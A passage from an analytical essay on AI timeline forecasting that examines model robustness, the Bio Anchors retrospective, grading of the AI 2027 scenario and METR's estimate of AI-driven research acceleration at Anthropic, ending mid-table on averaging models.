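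Kwa drew the parameters from ranges that were mostly educated guesses. For example, automation in January 2026 was between 25% and 50%, and β was between 0.3 and 1. The median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032 (the write-up gives both mid-2032 and the end of 2032). By 2035, research output in most simulations was 300 to 3,000 times the current level.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis falls between the two kinds described above, since it fixes one parameter at a time but samples all the others. Slow automation and rapidly diminishing returns delay the date most. With β at 0.9, the median is still 2034. The median reaches 2036 only when 1/v, the slowness of automation, is above 3.6, meaning that effective compute must rise more than 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and high β. But 1/v ranges up to 4.2,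 so on these figures slow automation alone could be enough.

### One change at a time

Kwa takes the result as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. That is reasonable, but a rebuild with this many changes can't show which of them matter, because a change that delays the date may cancel one that brings it forward.

Changing one thing at a time in Kwa's own model is more informative. The table comes from a rough calculation that sets every parameter to the middle of its range, which puts 99% automation in early 2033. Every row starts in January 2026 with 37.5% automation and software efficiency growing 5x a year.

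| Structural change | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
| CES with an exponent of −0.15 instead of Cobb-Douglas | Early 2033 |
| Further automation does not speed up research | Late 2033 |
| The automation curve levels off at 105% | Early 2030 |
| The automation curve levels off at 98% | Never |

As Kwa had argued to Lifland, the choice of Cobb-Douglas barely affects the date. More surprisingly, removing the feedback from automation to research delays the date by only about nine months. In this calculation, research output rises nearly 600-fold by the start of 2035. Growth in compute contributes a factor of about 110, while human and AI labour together contribute a factor of about 5.

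Kwa's model of AI research automation mostly extrapolates compute. If compute stopped growing in 2030, 99% automation would be delayed until around 2050. One reader altered the model to allow stronger bottlenecks and was surprised that they added only about two years. The reader found that the compute path and the shape of the automation curve had much more influence. Kwa agreed that the curve is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

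### The claim about 2036

After trying variations of both models, Kwa concluded that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like growth in compute and labour slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing else useful for companies to scale up.

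These exceptions exclude much of what could make the claim false. In the calculation above, the compute path was one of the few things that could move the date by decades, and a halt in compute growth is a large part of what Kwa counts as a wall. The exception for deliberate slowdowns also now matters in practice. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarises a report in Ars Technica, Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 over concerns about safety and self-improvement.

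What remains of the claim depends on assumptions that the two models share:

- A single quantity, effective compute, determines how much AI can automate.
- Automation follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of that quantity.
- Compute follows a preset path. After 2030, Kwa's path approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.
- Data never holds progress back separately.

The logistic curve is the weakest of these. Kwa chose it because it is the simplest curve between 0 and 1 and it seems intuitive that each unit of progress should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. But if Naam is right that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks, each unit of progress may automate a shrinking fraction. No value of *v* can represent that, and neither model would show it.

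The endpoint doesn't quite match the claim either. AI in Kwa's model never automates all of AI research, so the model can't produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs no people. Kwa treats 99% automation as close enough, but it isn't if the last 1% includes choosing what to work on.

Some informed people expect much later dates for related milestones. An essay from Epoch AI gives its author's median for the full automation of remote work as about 20 years away. Remote work covers much more than AI research and the number is a personal judgement, so this isn't a direct counterexample. One of the modellers behind the AI Futures Model found Kwa's model implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that their own overall view was more uncertain. In August 2026, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, but Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October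 2070, even if development went as fast as technically feasible.

A fair version of Kwa's claim is that models with these four assumptions tend to give dates before 2036 if compute keeps growing. That is still useful, because a sceptic can see which assumptions to dispute.

### Which input to keep

The result of a comparison can depend on which input stays the same. A later analysis by Kwa (2026) is an example. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more productive this made a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, assuming AI didn't help with anything else.

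The answer could depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. Kwa held code *output* at 8x and varied σ. The last column below holds coding *speed* at 8x instead.

| σ | Researcher uplift if code output is 8x | Researcher uplift if coding speed is 8x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75x | 2.2x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 2.91x | 4.5x |

Code output constrains the answer better because it reflects how researchers spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster, so only a speed-up of about 23x could have produced 8 times the code. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speed-up of about 5x is enough. The answer is similar in both cases because the larger speed-up nearly offsets the poorer substitution.

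Kwa points out that the cancellation is partly luck, since it is almost exact when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. The result may therefore become less robust as the inputs change. If Anthropic's code output reached 30x, for example, the same three elasticities would give uplifts of about 3.5x, 5.5x and 8.5x.

Every row also assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Kwa first relaxed this assumption by letting AI speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which reduced the uplift to between 2.33x and 2.66x. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line counts to the same extent, the range falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks the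 uplift is probably about 2.5x, but estimates that agree across elasticities could still share an error in how code is counted.

### When agreement is evidence

Biologists and philosophers have argued about this problem for sixty years. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models all give a similar result, which he called a robust theorem, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

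His example of a theorem that is *not* robust deserves more attention from forecasters than the slogan gets. In the standard logistic model of population growth,

dx/dt = r × x × (K − x) / K

a species with a higher growth rate *r* has a smaller average population when its environment, and so the sustainable population K, keeps changing. A quite different model, of many predators and prey with no K at all, gives the same result. Two models agree, but Levins traced the agreement to a property they share by accident. In both, a high *r* speeds up crashes as well as growth, and nobody had meant *r* to do that. Adding outside predators that eat a fixed fraction *p* of the population each year can reverse the result. In a constant environment, the population then settles at K × (1 − p/r), which *rises* with *r*.

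In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to the whole method. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument. If at least one model in the set is true, anything all the models imply must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Modellers are nearly always in one of those two situations. Orzack and Sober also complained that comparing models seems to offer evidence without anyone observing the world.

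In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that a model is usually partly true. He considered models that share a part C but differ in other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C together with each V gives the result R, and the Vs cover every plausible alternative, then C alone is enough for R. Modellers use observation to choose C and to test what follows from it.

Weisberg defends a similar position with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of average predators to average prey is

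r × b / m

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *b* is how efficiently predators turn prey into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. Limiting the prey's food supply destroys the model's endless cycles, but the pesticide still has the same effect. So does a further version in which predators can eat only so much.

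For Weisberg, the modeller has found a conditional statement that, other things being equal, if a system has the common structure, it will have the common result. Anyone applying this to a real lake or field must still show that the structure is present and that nothing else overrides it.

Agreement between AI models seems to support only conditional conclusions. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model together support the claim that if effective compute keeps growing and automation is a logistic function of it, AI will do nearly all AI research by the mid-2030s. Their agreement is not evidence for those two assumptions. Levins was mainly interested in qualitative results, such as which of two quantities is larger. Agreement that compute matters more than the exact form of the research equation is easier to trust than agreement on a year.

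Climate scientists have faced the same difficulty with real ensembles. Research centres run standard experiments on their own models and pool the results, but they also borrow each other's code. Norway's model took its atmosphere component from an American model, and an Australian model combined a British atmosphere component with an American ocean component. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that an ensemble of 24 models contained about as much independent information as 8. Models can also share errors. For decades, most produced a second band of heavy tropical rain south of the equator in the Pacific, where the real rainfall is much lighter.

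A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If *n* models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging them helps as much as averaging this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.09 between them, 24 models provide about as much information as 8 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of models provides more information than two independent ones would.

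### Three anchors and one model

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and saw the agreement as some reason for more confidence. Lifland and colleagues called the agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecasts were robust, but stressed that they were still very uncertain.

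The agreement between the three methods deserves some weight because they use different data (benchmark results, staff surveys and company accounts), and a large error in one would probably have produced a date far from the other two.

The three anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute that AC requires. The AI Futures Model then turns each requirement into a date using the same compute path and research equations. If chip supplies run short in 2027, all three dates move later. Agreement among the anchors is therefore evidence about the requirement, but it provides almost no evidence about the rest of the model.

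Kokotajlo also chose the uncertain numbers for all three methods, so they all depend on his judgement, however good it may be. Someone who expects AC soon is likely to assume a faster uplift trend and to accept a lower time horizon and a smaller revenue as sufficient, even without looking at any results. The overall medians for AC that month were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The forecasters' medians thus differed by up to 26 months, while Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same answer.

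Very close agreement is a little suspicious. The guess about revenue at AC could by itself move the date by 15 months. If three independent methods each had errors of about that size, their dates would normally be spread over a year or more. Kokotajlo's dates may have been closer together by luck, or because the same opinion about when AC will come influenced all three.

He mentioned a fourth method, checking how fast events were moving compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027. This method avoids the AI Futures Model's equations, but Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, and the AI Futures Project judges the pace partly by coding uplift.

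The same question arises for the November update, in which Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations as well as the full model. Most put SAR in 2027, and an extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift put it in mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate of how far AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic, and others use Anthropic's own figures. Tadepalli argues that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of that acceleration. If so, methods that attribute most of it to AI will be wrong in the same direction, and adding another such method won't correct the error.

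### Choosing the alternatives

A rebuild is useful when it changes an assumption that the conclusion may depend on. If an examiner replaced Cobb-Douglas with CES in Kwa's model and the date didn't change, that would be almost no evidence that the date is robust. To choose what to change, the examiner can go through the list of fixed assumptions, ask whether the conclusion could survive if each were false, and replace those where the answer is no or unclear. In Kwa's model, that suggests changing the automation curve and the compute path.

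At least one alternative should come from someone who rejects the conclusion, because modellers who agree with each other tend to vary the things they have already thought about. Tadepalli might propose a model in which the step from SAR to TED-AI is delayed by the need for data from outside AI research. Naam might propose one in which automation of real work lags further behind the benchmarks as AI improves.

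Each alternative model has to be refitted to the same observations and used to estimate the same endpoint. The examiner should write down which observation stays fixed, since whether Kwa's uplift estimate looked robust depended on whether code output or coding speed was held fixed. It also helps to repeat the comparison with the inputs expected in a few years, because the models may agree only near current inputs.

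Changes should be made one at a time first, then in pairs. A ceiling on automation and slower growth in compute might each delay the predicted date by a year, but together delay it by ten. Testing every pair from a list of 13 assumptions would take 78 runs, so it makes sense to test only pairs of assumptions that had some effect alone, plus any that are obviously connected.

Anyone who reports that several models agree should list the code, equations, data and input paths the models share, and say whether the same people chose the numbers. If five models use the same compute path, their agreement counts as only one test of that path. Agreement between two models that share very little is stronger evidence than agreement among a dozen variants of either one.

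## Testing a model's structure against later events

Later events provide new observations, unlike comparisons between models. But a wrong forecast does not by itself show which part of the model caused the error.

The one-ingredient model from the first section, T = 4 / g, predicts that the endpoint will arrive in year 4 if effective compute grows 10x a year. Suppose it hasn't arrived by year 5. Compute may have grown more slowly than the modeller assumed, or AI may need something the model leaves out, and the missed date is consistent with both explanations.

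The modeller can distinguish a wrong input from a structural error by checking the model's predictions of effective compute for each year. If compute grew only 3.6x a year, the modeller can enter that number and get a wait of 7.2 years, so the delay needs no other explanation yet. If compute grew 10x a year as assumed, the model has failed on correct inputs, which is what Strong, Oakley and Chilcott mean by structural error.

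The corrected number has to come from measuring the input itself. Choosing 2.15x because it produces the right date is the tuning trick again.

Timeline models are harder to test than this example because their endpoints are still in the future. An examiner can check a model's intermediate predictions against events, but can compare its final date only with other people's forecasts, which are much weaker evidence.

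### Bio Anchors

Cotra's Bio Anchors report is old enough to check against later events. It estimated how many FLOP it would take to train an AI that matches humans, using several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected the growth of effective compute, and calculated when there would be enough to train a human-level AI. The median date was 2053.

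In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why that date now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Davidson's updated version of the model with figures from Epoch AI. Those figures combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections based on companies' plans.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
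|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but ignored the length of training runs, which has been growing. The gap is therefore mainly due to a wrong parameter, but most of the remaining quarter seems to come from a missing variable.

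Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper, for which researchers retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 model halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has built yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

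Without her reduction, the rate would still have been far below 3.0x. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching a 2012 model at image recognition was an easy task by then. The wrong number therefore came from the structural assumption that one rate of algorithmic progress applies to every task.

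Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model and got a date of 2030. Alexander gives Davidson's original date as 2043, though other versions and settings of that model gave dates from about 2040 to 2045. Crox kept the equations and changed only the inputs, which he took from data on compute and algorithms rather than from anyone's opinion about when AI would arrive, so the result is good evidence that parameters caused much of the error.

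Alexander goes further and writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close. But Crox's 2030 comes from Davidson's version, which adds a feedback that Cotra's lacked, from AI to AI research. A rough calculation can separate the two changes. At 3.6x a year, effective compute gains 0.56 factors of ten annually, and at 10.7x it gains 1.03, so covering the same distance takes 54% as long. Counting from 2020 gives:

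| Equations | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2053 | about 2038 |
| Davidson's version | 2043 | about 2032 (2030 in Crox's run) |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone, without the faster growth in training compute, would move the Bio Anchors date from 2053 to about 2040, which is much closer to Crox's result of 2030 but still ten years later. Of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030, the inputs explain 13 to 15, depending on whether one changes them before or after the equations. These figures assume steady growth, which neither model does exactly, but they suggest that the original structure also contributed to the gap.

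The date of 2030 also does not show that Davidson's structure is right. Alexander says it "matches the current vibes", but many of the forecasts behind those vibes come from models that also rely on effective compute.

### How the critics of Bio Anchors fared

Most early critics thought the model had deeper faults than a wrong growth rate. Many objected to the anchors, which included the computation performed by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. According to Alexander, the choice of anchors turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that has to plan over hours to days, barely changes the forecast. At a growth rate of 10.7x a year, a tenfold error in an anchor moves the date by only about a year. Alexander can't tell whether the weighted average worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

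Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more fundamental objection. He expected a new way of building AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Similarly, someone in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on existing methods. If Yudkowsky was right, changing the model's growth rates could not fix it. Alexander concludes that no such shift has happened so far, because progress has mostly followed the scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to its training compute.

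That verdict is fair, but the model left out one important change. In 2024, companies began to train AI to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster at about the time these systems appeared, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Alexander considers this change too small to explain much of Bio Anchors' error. Even so, progress sped up for a reason that a model of training compute does not include.

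Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before the 2050s even if existing methods were slow, because people would then look for better ones and probably find them. He seems to have been right that the 2050s were too late, but apparently because existing methods progressed quickly. Since his argument allowed for both routes, this outcome gives little support to the one he emphasised. His structural objection also remains open, because AI could still need a missing ingredient to reach Cotra's endpoint.

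The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors, though elaborate, depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. Alexander never fully understood this objection, and he expects advanced AI to arrive before Moore's law fails, in which case the assumption will not have caused an error. But nostalgebraist also briefly mentioned that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition. So nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model could depend on one or two weak numbers, but emphasized the wrong one.

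Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did best. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn also objected that the model used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and for the time compute prices take to halve. This made the model overconfident, as it gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Cotra let readers change these numbers on an interactive page, but the published spread of forecasts includes uncertainty about a number only if the simulation varies it.

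### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many more intermediate predictions than Bio Anchors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measurable quantity was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

The average hides large differences:

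| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

Software research uplift was furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted level by the graders' own estimate. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed this out and complained that the 65% figure mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which is closer to real use, had since overtaken the prediction.

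These differences are more informative about structure than the average is. Time horizons were on schedule while uplift was far behind, which suggests that longer time horizons did less to speed up research than the scenario assumed. If every quantity had instead moved at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would have had the right relationships, and changing one parameter could have corrected its speed.

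A forecast can also miss because its starting value was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of the shortfall in uplift to having overestimated it in early 2025. Their estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 is similar to their original estimate for the scenario's start. So the examiner has to check both whether uplift reached the predicted level and whether it grew as predicted from a lower starting point.

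The grade also depends on the choice of curve and averaging method. Time horizons moved at 66% of the predicted pace, instead of 104%, when measured against the erroneous curve that the project originally published. Averaging individual predictions rather than categories raises the overall result from about 65% to 75%, although the graders consider that a worse method.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts actual progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* and ranks that scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd also notes that the scenario described the outcome its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median. They should therefore have expected somewhat slower progress than it described.

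Converting a pace of progress into a new date also requires a model. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in compute and labour to slow, and the AI Futures Model's estimate was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### METR's estimate

In November 2026 the forecasts went wrong in the opposite direction. METR studied research at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

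The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio of the new rate to the old.

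That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method itself. To compare models that took different tests, an index of this kind has to estimate how hard each test is. The harder the newest tests are relative to the old ones, the more a model that solves them has improved. When METR tried other assumptions about task difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, as 凤凰网 explains.

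The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including every developer's models lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR allows for such problems in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

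METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI, and guessed about 80%. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that.

The AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7 comes from these figures. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

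and it is easy to repeat with METR's other figures:

| Overall pace | Share of the acceleration due to AI | AI-driven acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9x | 80% | 2.5x |
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| 1.1x | 80% | 1.1x |

Anyone testing the forecast should therefore ask how sure they are of the observation before looking for a fault in the forecast. The project's most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 or more. A factor of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

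Structure also affects what an observed acceleration implies about the parameters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the increase in labour is the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Her final estimate is about tenfold, because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up. Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave about twelvefold, though METR put little weight on them.

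The labour needed to speed up algorithmic progress threefold depends on the CES exponent. It is 9 times the original amount under Cobb-Douglas, where the exponent is zero, 11 times with an exponent of −0.15 and 22 times with an exponent of −0.4. A report of 12x is not enough to tell the first two apart. The tenfold uplift is therefore not purely a measurement, because it also depends on the chosen equation.

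### Filtering the simulations

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they had to explain an observation that was very unlikely under their model.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, and in those the median date for SAR is February 2027. They then also required the acceleration to have been 1.2 times in May. This made the dates later, because the acceleration grows more slowly between May and November than in a typical run that reaches 1.7.

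Filtering is a sensible way to update the parameters. It discards runs that do not match the observation, and the remaining runs show which combinations of values are compatible with it. But these runs all use the same equations as before, including the preset path for compute.

The invented model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the modeller has run it with growth rates between 3.6x and 10x a year, and the endpoint has not arrived by year 6. Filtering removes every run that predicted an earlier date. The remaining runs have growth rates below about 4.6x a year and predict the endpoint between years 6 and 7.2. In that world, however, compute is really growing 10x a year and the endpoint will come in year 12. Filtering has compensated for the missing ingredient by moving the growth rate away from its true value, and the new forecast is confident but wrong. By year 8, filtering has removed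 all the runs.

In year 5, the modeller could have found the fault by filtering the runs on two observations together, 10x growth and no endpoint yet. No run has both. If each observation alone leaves plenty of runs but the two together leave almost none, the equations may be wrong, or at least the parameter ranges.

The filtered runs of the AI Futures Model make a prediction that people could check. In the median case, they give AI the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is one reason their dates are earlier than those from a simple extrapolation of research taste, which gives July or September 2027. According to EconoTimes, METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. This is a reason to doubt that the filtered runs describe the real situation at Anthropic, though not a conclusive one, since taste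 and independence are different. Naam's data on the short tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google give another reason for doubt.

A surprising observation should also change how much people trust the structure, and filtering one model can't do that. Suppose someone gives the model's structure an 80% chance of being right and a rival structure 20%. The first gave the observation a 4% chance and the rival gave it 40%. The probability of the rival is now

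(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 71%

In this example, the observation makes the initially less plausible structure the more probable one. If the modeller had filtered only the first model's runs, the 4% that matched the observation would have looked like a successful update.

The calculation needs a rival model that assigned a probability to the observation. The simple models that the AI Futures Project added in November do not provide one, because they extrapolate recent trends, but they are useful because they depend on fewer of the main model's equations. For example, extrapolating the level of automation at Anthropic gives late 2027 without modeling any effect of automation on the speed of research. The extrapolation of research taste is less independent because it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

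The project also listed possible reasons for the error but reached no strong conclusion. The model's history suggests that the problem may lie in the assumed speed-ups before full automation. Smaller assumed speed-ups were a significant reason for the later dates in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and METR's estimate concerns those same speed-ups. Fixing the interpolation bug was still right, but the new speed-up estimates may have been too low.

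### Rival explanations of the acceleration

After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist suggested in a thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that much of the acceleration may have nothing to do with AI helping researchers. The pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but did not double at Anthropic until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, only later. Progress in the industry's best models has not sped up twice, though one might expect that if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first.

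This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and would remove most of the surprise. The AI Futures Model gave a low probability to a large *AI-driven* acceleration, so it may have been right if Anthropic was only catching up. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But its claim that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't weigh it against nostalgebraist's argument.

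Others have asked whether the data show faster growth or only a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump when the company introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, but argues that unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. If so, AI could still be speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure.

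The filter assumes a factor of 1.2 in May, but the date when the acceleration began is uncertain too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If progress sped up earlier and has grown more slowly since, the filtered forecasts should be later.

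These explanations make different predictions about the index over the following year:

| Explanation | Points gained in the next year |
|---|---|
| One jump, with no lasting change in pace | about 15 |
| One jump and a moderately faster pace | about 24 |
| Reasoning training arrived late at Anthropic | about 29 |
| AI speeds up research more and more | over 29 |

A gain of 29 points would not rule out AI-driven acceleration. Cotra points out that AI has to help more and more just to sustain the faster pace, because new ideas get harder to find. Data from OpenAI would help to separate the last two explanations. Reasoning already sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024, so if AI assistance is now driving progress, OpenAI should speed up a second time. Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning would give no reason to expect that.

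## Reporting a forecast when the structure is in doubt

Telling these explanations apart could take another year of results, and forecasters have to publish dates in the meantime. Forecasters who publish a model's output unchanged are still making a judgment about its structure. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that anyone who treats the share of simulations with a given result as the probability of that result has implicitly judged the model's structure to be perfect.

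"Model-land" is their name for the imaginary world in which the equations are exactly right. If 70% of runs reach AC by 2030, the probability of that is 70% in model-land. In the real world, something the model can't represent may turn out to matter, which they call a Big Surprise. For example, before the financial crisis of 2007–08, many academics and central banks used economic models with no financial sector. A banking collapse may well have been impossible in those models, whatever values anyone entered.

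How to correct for this depends on the task. A weather service issues thousands of forecasts with the same system, so its record shows how often it is wrong. Nobody can build such a record for the temperature in 2100, so in 2013 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, used expert judgment. It gave only about a two-thirds chance that the temperature in 2100 would fall within the range that covered the central 90% of model results. This raised the chance of a temperature outside that range from 10% to about 33%.

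Forecasting the date of SAR is more like forecasting the temperature in 2100 than forecasting tomorrow's weather, so a good record on intermediate predictions such as time horizons is only weak evidence that the forecast date is accurate.

### Adjusting the result by judgment

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for AC. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added one year to the whole forecast, then gave somewhat more probability to both very early and very late dates.

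Someone who widens a forecast thinks the model may be wrong, while someone who shifts it also claims to know in which direction. Lifland had some reason to make that claim. The previous model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, Lifland's own median had been 2030, and by the end of 2025 the later date looked more accurate.

However, the direction of one forecasting error is weak evidence about the direction of the next. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved both forecasters' dates earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues came to expect even SAR in 2027, whereas Lifland's December forecast had given only a 10% chance of AC by mid-2027. If the November forecast is right, the model's date was too late and the adjustment increased the error. The 2030 date for a superhuman coder would also look worse than the 2028 date it replaced.

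Halstead's August 2026 adjustments to takeoff, the randomly chosen caps (two, five or ten years, or none) and the six-month minimum in a quarter of runs, are easier to examine because they are explicit rules. Their effect on the results is easy to work out:

| Time from AC to TED-AI | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|
| Under six months | Falls by a quarter |
| Over two years | Falls by a quarter |
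| Over five years | Falls by half |
| Over ten years | Falls by three quarters |

One reason for the caps was Halstead's view that AI's effect on chip production would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. But if the model gave such takeoffs a 40% chance, the caps would reduce it only to 20%. Anyone who accepts Halstead's reasoning might therefore want stricter caps.

Halstead also thought the model was too confident about AC, and lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second change nearly doubles the chance that AC comes after January 2035. If anything, Halstead's correction is modest, because the IPCC made a larger one to models based on much better tested theory.

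Forecasters need to revise their adjustments whenever the model changes. Suppose Lifland's forecast is later than the model's because the model leaves out data shortages. If the modellers then add data as a variable, keeping the whole adjustment would count the shortage twice. Forecasters can avoid this more easily if they publish the size of each adjustment separately.

### Averaging several models

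Forecasters can also give each of several models a weight and average their probabilities. The figures in this example are invented:

| Model | Weight | Chance of AC by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 50% | 70% |
| Data shortages slow progress | 30% | 40% |
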